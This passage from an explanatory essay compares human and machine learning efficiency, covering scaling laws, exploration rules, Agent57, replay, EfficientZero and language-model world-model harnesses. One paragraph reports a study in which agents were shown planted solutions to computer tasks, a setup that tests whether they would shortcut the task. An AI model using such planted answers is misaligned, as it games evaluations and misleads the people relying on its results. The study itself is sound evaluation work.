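which makes the model-size term b/a times the data term. With an infinitely large model the size term disappears, and the data term can grow by a factor of 1 + b/a before the loss returns to its old value. If D′ is the smaller amount of data that now suffices, then

$$\frac{D}{D'} = \left(1+\frac{b}{a}\right)^{1/b} = \left(1+\frac{0.28}{0.34}\right)^{1/0.28} \approx 8.5$$

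Patel rounds this to 10. A finite increase in model size reduces the data needed by a smaller factor. The LessWrong essay argues that size explains part of the brain's efficiency, and puts the brain's synapse count at 15 times the rumoured number of weights in Anthropic's Claude Mythos. If a synapse is worth one weight, then by the formula a model 15 times larger would need about a quarter of the data.

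Patel claims that different constants wouldn't change his conclusion, which is true for any plausible values. If a and b were equal, an infinitely large model would save a factor of 2^(1/b). To save a factor of 50,000, b would have to be about 0.064, less than a quarter of the fitted value.

The calculation assumes that the formula holds for models far larger than any used to fit it and the training method stays the same. It also holds the loss constant, although people never reach a leading model's loss. As the LessWrong essay notes, even the language models of 2022 predicted the next token better than people do. People learn to reason and work from little text without learning to predict text especially well, so a formula for loss cannot give the exact size of their advantage.

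*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) points out that the formula also treats repeated text as if it were new. This matters to developers because the computing used for pretraining grows about fourfold a year, while the supply of web text grows by 3 per cent. These growth rates come from *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025), which examines how much a model could learn from limited text with unlimited computing.

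They used 200 million tokens, the same as Patel's figure for a person. With ordinary methods, too many passes through the text or too large a model eventually made predictions on new text worse. This is *overfitting*, in which a model learns accidental details of its training data. The team countered it with *weight decay*, which pulls the weights towards zero, at up to 30 times the usual strength. They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. By extrapolating to infinitely many infinitely large models, they estimated that ordinary training would need 5.17 times as much data to match the result. For the best combination they actually trained, five models with 1.4 billion weights each, ordinary training would need 3.75 times as much.

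The factor of 5.17 already includes the benefit of infinite size, so it is not additional to Patel's 8.5. Kim and colleagues found a larger saving in data when they gave a pretrained model further training in mathematics. Averaging the predictions of eight models trained on 4 billion tokens gave a slightly higher score than one model trained on 73 billion. But the single model used settings from earlier work, and changing one of them, the batch size, had already raised the average score on the smaller dataset from 30.6 to 34.5 per cent.

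More passes over the same data help only up to a point. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) adds an overfitting penalty to the Chinchilla formula and finds that, beyond some number of repetitions, compute is better used on a larger model. Strong weight decay reduces the penalty coefficient by about 70 per cent. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) converts each reused token into an equivalent amount of fresh text, and treats the lowest loss obtainable from a fixed dataset as a limit that more training can only approach.

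Developers could therefore get more out of their data than they usually do, but savings of five or even twenty times are small beside a ratio of 50,000. Patel concludes that people are on a different scaling curve. His calculation supports this if he means that larger versions of current models won't learn from as little text as people do, but it doesn't show how different a more efficient learning method would have to be.

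### Evolution and the senses

A common objection to Patel's comparison is that evolution has already done people's pretraining. He replies that the human genome, at 3 gigabytes, is too small to hold anything like the weights of a leading model, which take up terabytes. The genome actually holds only about 750 megabytes, because it has about 3 billion base pairs and each one, with four possible values, stores 2 bits.

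Useful prior knowledge can be compact, however. In the guessing game, the learner needed fewer answers because it knew where to look first. Patel accepts that evolution may have supplied good learning rules and goals while leaving the brain's connections to form during life. Dubey and colleagues note that infants have a basic notion of objects by two months and group things by similarity at three to five months, but do not recognise individual objects quickly until 18 to 24 months. The assumptions that mattered most in Dubey's video game appear earliest in life, which is consistent with either inheritance or very early learning.

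Patel adds that even if pretraining only gives a model what evolution gave humans, the model should then be able to learn new skills as easily as an educated adult. Instead, AI companies pay hundreds of experts to produce examples for each skill. His evidence is mainly data suppliers' job advertisements, which show what companies buy rather than the minimum a model needs. According to the LessWrong essay, however, a pretrained model can often use an unfamiliar programming interface after reading its documentation once. Both can be true, since following instructions within a session is easier than becoming reliable at a profession.

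The two sides also disagree about driving. Patel says that a teenager learns in about 20 hours, and the LessWrong essay replies that those hours follow nearly two decades of other experience. Steven Byrnes, a researcher whose views the essay disputes, grants this in a comment but says that no existing algorithm could go through 18 years of general experience and then learn to drive in 30 hours. The essay's author responds that such a system might need a computer too big for a car, and gives a 60 per cent chance that a much larger version of an existing method could match human drivers after about two years of varied driving. Nobody has built such a system, so Byrnes's challenge remains open.

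Another objection is that people learn from sight, sound and touch as well as words. Patel estimates that this raises a person's total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, which would still leave models with at least ten times as much. The LessWrong essay arrives at a far higher number by counting the signals that leave the eye. It assumes about 12 million bits a second for both eyes together, and 200 million waking seconds by age 12:

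$$1.2\times10^{7} \times 2\times10^{8} = 2.4\times10^{15}\ \text{bits}$$

At about 4 bits per token, 40 trillion tokens contain 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits, so the child would have received 15 times as much information as the model. But what a person sees changes little from one second to the next, and the essay says its total doesn't allow for repetition over longer periods. Nobody knows how much of the signal is new, so neither estimate settles the comparison.

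The experience of blind people is better evidence. Byrnes believes, though he says he hasn't checked, that vision supplies more than 99 per cent of the brain's sensory data. Yet people born blind are about as capable as anyone else except at tasks that require sight. Mueller, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge*, likewise note that blind children learn language largely without difficulty, although they also cite research linking sight to faster learning. If most of the data can disappear with so little effect, its volume can't explain why people learn efficiently. The kind of experience may matter more than the amount, since blind children still handle objects, hear speech in context and test their guesses about the world through touch and sound.

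### Spreading the cost

Patel thinks inefficient training may not matter much commercially. No one would hire a person who had to read every public program before writing one, but a company can train a model once and use what it learned in billions of sessions. The LessWrong essay argues that models could automate jobs rapidly even if they always needed 100 times as much data as people. According to the essay, people keep an advantage where automation would cost more than their wages and the work changes faster than a model can learn it.

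This reasoning depends on the knowledge staying useful. A hypothetical £1 billion training run costs 10p per use if the model is used 10 billion times, but £100 per use if an opponent finds a way round it after 10 million. The new tactic needn't waste the whole investment, because a general understanding of language or of how objects move stays useful when an opponent changes tactics, though knowledge of one opponent's habits, like the *Pong* agents' reliance on the other paddle, may not.

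## How a learner chooses what to try

A learner has to try things to find out what its prior knowledge doesn't cover. Trying an option to learn about it is called *exploration*, and using the best option found so far is called *exploitation*. Each attempt used for one is unavailable for the other.

Suppose a learner is trying to open a lock with 20 steps and two choices at each step. A wrong choice returns it to the start, and the only reward comes when the lock opens. If the learner chooses at random, it gets all 20 steps right about once in 2²⁰ (1,048,576) attempts. If it remembers how far each choice led, it needs 11 attempts on average and never more than 21, because each failed attempt eliminates one of the 20 wrong choices.

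Neither learner receives any reward until the lock opens. The one with a memory succeeds sooner because it also learns from how far it got. This advantage depends on the lock being reliable. If the right choice sometimes failed too, a single failure would not mean the choice was wrong, and the learner would have to repeat choices to be sure.

### Four rules for exploring

The simplest rule is *random deviation*. The learner keeps an average Q_k of the rewards from each option k. It chooses a random option with probability ε, and otherwise chooses the option with the highest average. This works if something useful lies within a few random moves of what the learner already does. On the lock, every average stays at zero until the first success, so until then the learner is only guessing. Even after it has learned the combination, an ε of 0.1 makes it choose wrongly at 5 per cent of steps, so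 it opens the lock on only 36 per cent of attempts (0.95²⁰). Designers therefore often reduce ε during training.

*Optimism* directs exploration towards options the learner knows little about. The best-known version is the upper confidence bound rule, or UCB. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the learner has tried option k N_k times by round t, it chooses

$$a_t = \arg\max_k\left[\,Q_k + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{N_k}}\,\right]$$

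The square root is a bonus that shrinks as the learner tries the option more often. Suppose that after 100 rounds option A has averaged 0.6 over 90 tries and option B has averaged 0.4 over 10. A's score is 0.6 + 0.32 = 0.92 and B's is 0.4 + 0.96 = 1.36, so the learner tries B. If B keeps averaging 0.4, the learner tries it 25 more times before returning to A.

UCB assumes that rewards are stable and that there are few enough options to try each one. If it treated every combination of the lock as a separate option, it would have far too many to try. But a learner that applies optimism to the choice at each step, and includes the bonuses from later steps when it values earlier choices, will keep returning to untried choices until the lock opens.

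In *posterior sampling*, also called Thompson sampling, the learner keeps a probability distribution over the value θ_k of each option. It draws one value from each distribution and chooses the option with the highest draw:

$$\tilde\theta_k \sim P(\theta_k \mid \text{data}), \qquad a_t = \arg\max_k \tilde\theta_k$$

Suppose a learner starts by treating every success rate as equally likely. If one option has worked in 7 of 8 tries and another is untried, the learner will choose the untried option with probability 0.2. If the familiar option had worked in only 3 of 8 tries, that probability would be 0.6. This method doesn't require anyone to set an exploration rate, but someone must supply the starting distribution and a model of the noise. If the starting distribution gives the truth zero probability, the learner will never find it, like the player in the guessing game who considered only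 eight rules.

These methods need adapting for video games, where the same screen may hardly ever appear twice, so counting visits is useless. A *novelty bonus* uses a network's prediction error to estimate how unfamiliar a screen is. In one version, the network trains on every screen the agent sees to reproduce the output of a second network, whose weights are random and never change. The error is small for familiar screens and large for new ones.

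Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020), in *Agent57*, combined this long-term measure, α_t, with a short-term one that compares each screen with others from the same episode:

$$r_t = r^{e}_t + \beta\, r^{i}_t, \qquad r^{i}_t = r^{\text{episodic}}_t \cdot \min\{\max\{\alpha_t, 1\},\, 5\}$$

Here r^e is the game's own reward, r^i is the novelty bonus and β sets how much novelty counts. A room the agent has never entered might have an α of 4, which quadruples the bonus. As the room becomes familiar over many episodes, α falls to 1. On the lock, such a bonus would reward the learner for reaching a new step long before the lock opened.

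Novelty bonuses can mislead an agent when unfamiliar things are not worth seeing. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues give the example of a room with 225 squares and one coin, where picking up the coin ends the episode. If the novelty bonus is large, the agent does best by avoiding the coin and visiting all the other squares. Random events cause a different problem when the bonus comes from errors in predicting the next screen, since an agent could watch a television showing static forever and keep earning the bonus. The two-network method reduces this risk because the fixed network always gives the same output for the same screen.

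### What it cost to cover 57 Atari games

By 2020 the strongest game-playing agents had superhuman average scores on Atari but still learned almost nothing in some games. DeepMind's MuZero beat random play on *Beam Rider* by more than 270 times the human benchmark's margin, but scored about the same as random play on *Venture*. In games like *Venture*, an agent may have to take hundreds of actions before it gets its first reward.

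Agent57 was the first learning agent to beat the human benchmark on all 57 games in the standard collection. It trained 32 policies that ranged from purely exploitative to highly exploratory, and chose among them for each episode according to their recent scores. It passed the benchmark on 51 games within 5 billion frames, but the last game, *Skiing*, took 78 billion, or 41 years of continuous play at 60 frames a second.

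Exploration accounts for only part of the data a learner needs. In the game *Skiing*, as in chess, the reward comes only at the end, and it includes a penalty for each missed gate. Agent57 could connect the penalty to the mistake only by weighting distant rewards heavily, which made its estimates noisy and meant it needed more data.

Agent57's successor, MEME, beat the human benchmark on every game within 390 million frames, or 75 days of play. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues, 2022) reports that MEME needed 9 to 721 times fewer frames than Agent57, depending on the game, with a median of 35. The largest reduction was on *Skiing*, which is why the headline figure of 200 is so much higher than the median. MEME kept Agent57's novelty bonus, and much of the improvement came from learning more from the frames it collected. For example, it trained all 32 policies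 on every recorded game, whereas Agent57 trained only the policy that had played it.

Kapturowski and colleagues also warn that limiting agents to 100,000 actions per game, as a popular test does, encourages researchers to concentrate on games where exploration is easy.

### Language models that settle too early

A language model doesn't follow any of these rules unless someone programs it to. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2026), models passed 50 arithmetic questions, one at a time, to either of two helpers with success rates of 60 and 50 per cent. GPT-4, GPT-5 and the small model Qwen2.5-7B tended to settle on one helper, often the worse one, within a few rounds and stay with it. UCB usually favoured the better helper.

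The models' mistake was to stop comparing the helpers after so little evidence. Choosing the worse helper doesn't by itself show poor exploration, because even if a learner gave each helper 25 questions, the worse one would do at least as well as the other more than a quarter of the time. Prompting doesn't reliably prevent models from stopping too early. In the study's larger tests, models told to balance exploration and exploitation often did worse than a program that chose helpers at random.

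Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) found in *Semantic Bandits* that models explore less when the options' names suggest which one is good. This improves their results if the names are accurate and badly harms them if the names are misleading.

A model can also stop exploring because it runs out of ideas. Karim and Keon (2026), in *Explore or Confirm?*, simulated a protein laboratory with 160,000 possible candidates, of which 7 per cent work at all. A model has 60 noisy measurements, each of which can test a new candidate or repeat an earlier one, and must then nominate a winner. The best candidate is worth 8.76. For comparison, a simple program tried small changes to its best candidate and repeated some measurements. Karim and Keon used one artificial set of values and two from real proteins, including one called GB1:

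| | Repeats, artificial data | Value of winner | Repeats, GB1 | Value of winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75% | 7.62 | 63% | 4.78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 7.70 | 92% | 1.12 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91% | 7.76 | 96% | 0.84 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 7.67 | 19% | 6.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 7.69 | 11% | 4.90 |
| Simple program | 24% | 7.87 | 1% | 6.09 |

Results on the artificial data were similar, but on GB1 too much repetition led to very poor results. DeepSeek V3.1 tested an average of only 2.4 different candidates there. Caution about noise can't be the whole explanation, because the three models that repeated most still repeated at least half their measurements when every reading was exact. Giving the models a running summary of their results made little difference. Giving them a list of untried candidates reduced the repetition, and on GB1 it closed most of the gap between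 the winners chosen by Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 and those chosen by the simple program. Gemini 3.1 Pro repeated too little on the artificial data, where it often picked a winner based on one reading that was high by chance.

Karim and Keon disguised the proteins so that no model could answer from memory, which also removed any meaning that might have suggested what to try. Harris and Slivkins (2025), in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, found that language models are useful for proposing candidates when the options have meaning. The models were less useful for choosing the best option from the results, and every one tested did worse at this than a simple linear regression. This suggests using a language model to propose options and a conventional algorithm to decide how often to test each one.

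### When language models test their ideas

The models in the protein test did little or no reasoning before they answered, and reasoning changes how models explore. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, distinguish random exploration from directed exploration, in which the learner picks an option because it is uncertain about that option. In short games with two options, reasoning made models explore in a more directed and less random way, and brought some of them close to the human pattern.

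Reasoning models often state the hypotheses they are testing. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) counted about seven hypotheses in each reasoning record from biochemical tasks. About 45 per cent were reasons to exploit a promising value and 40 per cent were reasons to explore. The exploratory hypotheses seem to have affected the models' choices. In 78 per cent of cases, the model went on to choose a value that the exploratory hypothesis mentioned and no exploitative one did.

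Other models explore much less methodically. *Evaluating Inquiry Learning in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) classed only 22 per cent of exploration steps as strategic when models had no worked examples. Qwen-32B repeated an earlier hypothesis in up to 44 per cent of runs.

Exploring is also of little use if the model ignores what it finds. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) planted complete solutions in the environments of computer tasks. In 97.5 per cent of runs on one set of tasks, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b saw a note explaining how to display the solution, but it followed the note in only 0.5 per cent of runs. Giving models a file-editing tool made them less likely to use the solutions. A model trained not to cheat might leave a solution alone on purpose, but that wouldn't explain the effect of the tool. On a different set of tasks, raising the model's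 reasoning effort from low to high increased use of the solutions from 11 to 37 per cent.

Agents don't necessarily explore more when they have more time. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) made its agents wait 48 hours before writing a paper, unless another agent judged that they had explored enough, but they still committed to unpromising approaches too quickly. GPT-6 Astra's low action counts on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that newer models can explore efficiently in games where one observation may settle a question, but noisy results and open-ended research require more than that.

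### When an old option becomes good again

All these rules explore less as the learner becomes more certain, which is a weakness if an opponent can change what the options are worth. Suppose a UCB learner has two options with average rewards of 0.6 and 0.4. After 10,000 rounds it tries the worse one about once every 120 rounds, and after a million rounds about once every 16,000. If the worse option becomes the better one, the learner can't detect the change until it next tries that option. A learner whose ε has fallen to zero will never detect it. A novelty bonus may not help either, since the option can look the same as it did before.

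Averaging over a long history delays the response even when the learner's top-rated option gets worse. If an option has averaged 0.6 for 10,000 rounds and drops to 0.2, it takes another 10,000 rounds for the average to fall to 0.4. Agent57, which chose among policies whose values changed as they learned, avoided this problem by counting only recent episodes. With a window of 160 rounds, the average would reach 0.4 after 80. However, the window also discards older results that are still valid.

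Zhang and colleagues tested this kind of change with four options whose rewards drifted over 300 rounds. People lost the least reward. UCB and the language models relied too heavily on early favourites, with exploitation peaking around round 50. Reasoning brought some models closer to people and ahead of the standard algorithms, but even those models did almost no directed exploration. The models tested included o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which are now old.

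Another remedy is to start exploring again when performance suddenly changes. In *Adapting the Behavior of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Changing Action Spaces* (2026), an ordinary learner kept using an obsolete policy after its exploration rate had decayed. Another version used a statistical test to detect sudden changes in performance, reset its exploration rate, and recovered.

An instruction can change how a language model chooses what to try. Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, gave models three groups of interchangeable tools and changed which group was reliable without telling them. GPT-5.5 scored 0.14 for choosing the right group, largely because it called several groups at once, although this usually got the task done. When told to reuse the last tool that worked and switch after a failure, it scored 0.86. The same instruction hardly helped Xiaomi's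 MiMo-V2.5, which went from 0.13 to 0.15.

Both remedies depend on a visible failure. If an opponent stops defending against a tactic that the learner gave up long ago, the learner's rewards stay the same, so nothing prompts it to try the tactic again. It can find out only by continuing to test options that look bad. In the example with averages of 0.6 and 0.4, testing the worse option once every 100 rounds lowers the average reward by 0.002 per round and reveals a change within 100 rounds if one try is enough to show it. Whether that is often enough depends on how frequently the opponent changes tactics, which the learner can't reliably predict from the past.

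## Learning more from each interaction

Exploration determines which interactions a learner has, but how much it learns from them depends on the training method. Several methods let a learner reuse old interactions or learn from parts of them that it would otherwise ignore.

### Replay and its limits

An old interaction can become useful again when the learner finds out something new. Suppose a player walks from a hall into a cellar and picks up a coin worth 1 point. The player expects to earn 10 more points from the cellar and counts later points at 90 per cent of their value, so the walk is worth 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. If the player then discovers treasure beyond the cellar and raises the cellar's expected value to 20, the walk is worth 1 + 0.9 × 20 = 19. A learner that kept a record of the walk can correct its value without repeating the walk.

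This use of records is *replay*. The learner stores its interactions in a *replay buffer* and keeps training its network on random samples from them. In the algorithm DQN, a simpler relative of the DDQN agent that struggled with *Bait*, the network estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward from taking action a in state s. If the action earned a reward r and led to state s′, training moves the estimate towards

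$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

where γ is the discount on later rewards, 0.9 in the example.

The *replay ratio* is the number of updates per interaction. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox, 2026) gives DQN's ratio as 0.25. BBF ("Bigger, Better, Faster"), an agent from 2023, performs best at 8. At these ratios, DQN makes 25,000 updates over 100,000 interactions, while BBF makes 800,000.

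Too many updates can damage a network. When data are scarce, it may overfit to its first few games. Its training targets also depend on its own estimates. Taking the maximum of these favours overestimated actions, and further updates spread the error to earlier states. A network trained hard on early games may also lose *plasticity*, the ability to learn from later ones. BBF limits the damage by periodically resetting part of its network to random weights. The reset erases what those layers had learned but leaves the buffer intact, so the network relearns from a larger and more varied record than before.

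### Predicting more than the reward

In many games nearly every reward is zero, so a learner that trains only on rewards ignores most of what it sees. An *auxiliary task* gives it something else to predict. BBF, for example, learns to predict its own internal description of upcoming screens. Nobody has to label the data, because the later screens provide the right answers. A network that can predict where a ball will go must have some representation of the ball, which helps when it has to hit the ball to score.

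### Starting from another player's games

A *demonstration* is a record of how someone else performed the task. A learner that only copies it is unlikely to become much better than the demonstrator. If the record includes rewards, the learner can instead treat it as replay data and work out which actions were worth taking.

In *Human-Like Goalkeeping in a Realistic Football Simulation*, Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues (2025) used this approach to train a goalkeeper for the video game *EA SPORTS FC 25*. A development machine could run only about 120 interactions a second, while modern research environments run thousands. The game already had a hand-written goalkeeper, so the team recorded it playing. At first, half of each training batch came from these recordings and half from the learner's own games. Because the old goalkeeper had obvious weaknesses, the team stopped using its recordings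 after the first reset in each stage of training.

The learner made one update per interaction. Every 100,000 steps, the team completely reset the learner's networks and trained them on stored data alone before play resumed. Performance was much worse without the resets and the higher replay ratio. Without the recordings, the goalkeeper learned more slowly at first but ended up about as good.

The full method overtook the hand-written goalkeeper in less than a day, while a standard algorithm took four days to match it. In a separate test of 2,000 shots, the new goalkeeper succeeded 73.5 per cent of the time and the old one 65.6 per cent. The new goalkeeper also saved more shots from an experienced human player, 54.1 per cent against 48.3, but the test involved only one player and at most 400 games per goalkeeper, so that difference could be due to chance. Electronic Arts has since adopted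 the method for the latest game in the series.

### How EfficientZero plans and relearns

EfficientZero combines replay and an auxiliary task with a world model. Ye, Liu and colleagues built it on DeepMind's MuZero, which plans well but needs a lot of data (*Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, 2021).

One network encodes the screen as a *hidden state*, a list of numbers. A second predicts the next hidden state from the current one and an action. Others predict the reward at each step, the value of a state (the total reward still to come) and which actions look promising. The agent can therefore simulate a sequence of moves without generating images of the screen.

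Before each move, the agent simulates possible futures using *Monte Carlo tree search*. Starting from the current state, it repeatedly follows the most promising branch and extends it by one action. It chooses branches by adding a bonus for rarely tried actions to their estimated value, much as the UCB rule does. After a fixed number of extensions, the agent counts how often the search went through each possible first move. These counts are usually a better guide than the network's initial estimate, so the agent uses them to choose its move and later trains the network to match them.

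MuZero trains its world model only to predict rewards, values and policies, which provide too little training signal when data are scarce. EfficientZero also encodes the actual next screen and trains the model's predicted hidden state to match that encoding, which gives the model hundreds of numbers to learn from at each step.

EfficientZero also predicts the total reward over the next few steps instead of the reward at each one, because the exact timing of a reward can be hard to predict. In *Pong*, for example, it is easy to see that a motionless player will soon lose the point but hard to predict exactly when.

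The last change deals with old records. A stored game shows what happened when a weaker version of the agent was playing, so its later rewards may be lower than the current version would earn. EfficientZero uses only the first l recorded rewards, r_1 to r_l, then runs a fresh search with its current networks to find the value v of the state it has reached:

$$y = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \cdots + \gamma^{l-1} r_l + \gamma^{l} v$$

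The older the record, the smaller l is. The result y is the target for the network's estimate of the value of the record's first state.

### Results from two hours of Atari

The usual test for such agents is Atari 100k, which covers 26 Atari games. For each game, the agent gets 100,000 steps, and since every action lasts four frames, that is about two hours of play. Human testers also had about two hours to practise. A *human-normalised score* puts the games on one scale:

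$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{agent} - \text{random}}{\text{human} - \text{random}}$$

Random play scores 0 and the human tester scores 100 per cent. *EfficientZero V2* (2024) collects the results of earlier agents alongside its own:

| Agent | Year | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimPLe | 2019 | 44% | 14% |
| SPR | 2020 | 70% | 42% |
| EfficientZero | 2021 | 194% | 109% |
| BBF | 2023 | 225% | 92% |
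| EfficientZero V2 | 2024 | 243% | 129% |

SimPLe and SPR are now of historical interest. SimPLe learned to predict video of the game and trained its policy on the predicted video, while SPR introduced the auxiliary task that BBF later adopted. EfficientZero was the first agent to pass the human level on both the mean and the median. DQN had reached a similar level, with a mean of 220 per cent and a median of 96, but only after 500 times as much play. DQN was not designed to save data, so the factor of 500 overstates the progress since then.

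Each of EfficientZero's changes improved its score. Its median fell from 109 per cent to 34 without the auxiliary task, to 55 without the combined reward prediction, and to 84 without the correction for old records. MuZero scored 23 per cent with the same amount of play.

A few easy games can dominate the mean. EfficientZero scored 1,432 per cent on *Breakout*, and without that game its mean would fall from 194 to 145 per cent. The problem is worse for DreamerV3, another agent with a learned world model. *NASDAQ* (2026) reports a mean of 125 per cent and a median of 49 per cent for it.

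The median hides failures. EfficientZero beat the human score on 14 of the 26 games, so its median would still be 109 per cent if it had scored zero on the other twelve. On *Private Eye*, it scored only 0.1 per cent of the human level. V2 raised the median but scored zero on *Freeway*, where the original had reached 74 per cent of the human level. The averages reported for V2 also don't match the paper's own game scores, which give a mean of 268 per cent and a median of 123 per cent.

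Many researchers now prefer the *interquartile mean*, which drops the top and bottom quarters of the results and averages the rest. In November 2026, Feigenbaum and colleagues used it to test whether BBF would benefit from more weights. A single network about five times larger lowered the score from 84 to 72 per cent, probably through overfitting. Five separate networks that averaged their estimates raised it to 96 per cent, because averaging reduces the random errors that lead a learner to overrate actions. This took eight times as much computing as BBF, and the score is still below that of V2, whose published game scores give an interquartile mean of about 130 per cent. However, Feigenbaum and colleagues were limited to a replay ratio of 2 and expect a higher one to help.

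An agent that outperforms people on average may still learn some things very slowly. In the seven games of *Reason to Play* (2026), EfficientZero won 80 per cent of the levels at least once and people won 76 per cent. The median number of steps before a first win, averaged over the games, was 173 for EfficientZero and 73 for people. But in *Zelda*, a quarter of first wins took more than 24,000 steps for EfficientZero and more than 86 for people.

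### World models written as programs

A network usually needs thousands of interactions to become an accurate world model. A language model can write one as a program instead, drawing on what it already knows about games. EMPA also used programs, but in a language made for the purpose. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Schema*, let the language model write ordinary code, with its weights unchanged. Their harness expects a program P of the form

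$$(\hat{o}_{t+1}, z_{t+1}) = P(z_t, o_t, a_t)$$

P takes the current observation o, an action a and a memory z of things no longer in view. It returns a prediction ô of the next observation and an updated memory.

The harness runs every recorded action through the program and lists the wrong predictions, and the model revises the code until it fits the history. The model can then search inside the program for a series of actions that reaches a goal or tests a doubtful rule, without using moves in the real game. When the model chooses a plan, the harness carries it out one action at a time and cancels the rest at the first wrong prediction.

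In one puzzle, the solver must work out which strings of the letters a to d satisfy a hidden rule. After the string "a" passed, GPT-6 Astra wrote a program that accepted any string ending in "a". When "ba" failed, the model changed the program to require an "a" at both ends. Then "ac" passed, and the model switched to accepting strings with more a's than b's. Three more tests were consistent with this rule. After a total of twelve queries, the model answered all eight quiz questions correctly.

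That puzzle is from DiG-bench, a collection of text games with hidden rules. Over three runs at maximum reasoning effort, Astra won an average of 20.3 of the 21 public games with Schema and 18.0 with the basic harness. At medium effort the difference was much larger, 19.3 games against 8.7. On the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, Schema raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 from 58.7 per cent in the company's own coding harness to 99.2 per cent. With Schema, the model used 57 per cent as many actions as the human baseline.

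MazeBench, a three-dimensional maze with 256 rooms and 100 gems, tests whether such programs remain useful over a long game. In a single 36-hour run, Astra with Schema collected 33 gems in 27,819 actions. The 50 best human players collected a median of 29 gems and took about 66,000 actions on average. Early in the run, Astra worked out how sliding on ice works. About 25,000 actions later, it used the same code to plan a 38-move route through a new ice maze, and every prediction was correct.

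Zeng and colleagues ran these tests themselves. The training data of the models tested on ARC-AGI-3 predate the games' release, so the models are unlikely to have memorised solutions, but the harness's developers could still have tuned it to the public games.

To see which parts of Schema mattered, the team removed one at a time and ran Claude Opus 4.8 on ten of the hardest public ARC-AGI-3 games:

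| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Full Schema | 72.9% |
| No check against the history | 62.3% |
| No search inside the program | 59.2% |
| Prose notes instead of a program | 58.8% |
| No check while acting | 52.4% |

The last version shows how much harm an unnoticed error can do. In one game, the model assumed that refuelling stations were reusable and planned 43 moves on that basis. The first move contradicted the assumption, but without the check the system still made the other 42, and the player ran out of energy.

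Maintaining a program doesn't help in every game. *Tycho* (2026), a similar system, scored 9.4 percentage points higher with its best arrangement for maintaining a program than with no world model. But the median gain across the 25 games was zero, because the two versions scored the same on many of them. Schema's ten games were chosen for difficulty, which leaves more room for a program to improve the score.

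Writing and checking code doesn't have to cost more overall. On DiG-bench, Schema cost an estimated $3.40 in tokens per completed level, compared with $4.00 for the basic harness. Schema cost more on early levels and less on later ones, where the model could reuse its program.

### How much a pass or fail reveals

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models on tasks such as programming. In the simplest version, the model writes a solution, perhaps thousands of tokens long, and an automatic checker returns only a pass or a fail. If the model passes with probability p, the average information in that result is

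$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. This is at most 1 bit, when the model succeeds half the time. At a success rate of 1 per cent it is 0.066 + 0.014 = 0.08 bits, because the model nearly always fails and another failure reveals almost nothing. The same is true at 99 per cent. Tasks of middling difficulty are therefore the most informative.

A common training method compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces the better ones. At a 1 per cent success rate, all the attempts in a group of eight fail 92 per cent of the time (0.99⁸), which leaves no better attempt to reinforce. Even when an attempt succeeds, the result doesn't show which of its thousands of tokens contributed to the success.

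Richer feedback can help with both problems. If the checker runs ten independent tests and reports each result, it can supply up to ten bits, and the names of the failed tests suggest where the mistake is. More bits are not always more useful, since a long error message may describe a single missing bracket. But the gains can be large. EfficientZero's median score was three times as high when it learned from the next screen as well as from rewards, and Schema scored 10.6 points higher when the language model could see which of its predictions were wrong. Schema's improvement came from in-context adaptation, so it doesn't show how much the same feedback would improve training that changes the weights.

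### When the records describe an earlier opponent

All these methods assume that past interactions predict future ones. Suppose a buffer holds 100,000 interactions with an opponent who then changes tactics. After another 1,000 interactions, about 99 per cent of a random sample still predates the change, and a high replay ratio fits the network more closely to the old tactics.

EfficientZero's correction for old records allows for changes in the agent's own policy, but the recorded rewards and the world model still reflect the opponent's old tactics. Even in an unchanged game, the correction only partly reduced the error from old records. When Ye and colleagues tested it on *Up'n Down*, the average error in the value targets for the oldest games fell from 0.657 to 0.569, still higher than the 0.441 for the newest games without any correction.

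A program has a similar weakness because Schema checks it against the whole history. A program that predicts the opponent's new moves will fail on the old ones unless it also describes when the opponent changed. In a deterministic game, the check during play would reveal the change as soon as it made a prediction wrong. But if the opponent sometimes acts at random, one wrong prediction may be due to chance.

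The world model can also keep learning during play. *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?* (2026) compares such a model with a frozen one on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. In six games, continued learning raised the share of runs that cleared the first level by 40 to 100 percentage points. Across all 25 games, the average gain was 12 points, but the margin of error included zero.

Training on a new situation can also erase skills that are still useful. Sestini and colleagues retrained their goalkeeper on three situations it handled poorly, one after another, drawing half of each batch from earlier data to preserve its existing skills. Its success rate in the first situation rose from 28 to 78 per cent, then slipped to 69 after the other two rounds. In the second situation, it fell from 14 per cent to almost zero during the first round, rose to 60 after the second and dropped to 49 after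 the third. An opponent who returned to an old tactic would probably score more often than just after the goalkeeper had trained against it.

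## Adapting without retraining

Developers who retrain a system after every change of tactics always respond late, and they risk erasing old skills, as happened to the goalkeeper. They can instead prepare the system in advance to adapt with little new experience. *Meta-learning*, or learning to learn, aims to do this by training a system on many tasks and scoring it on how well it performs after a short period of adaptation to each.

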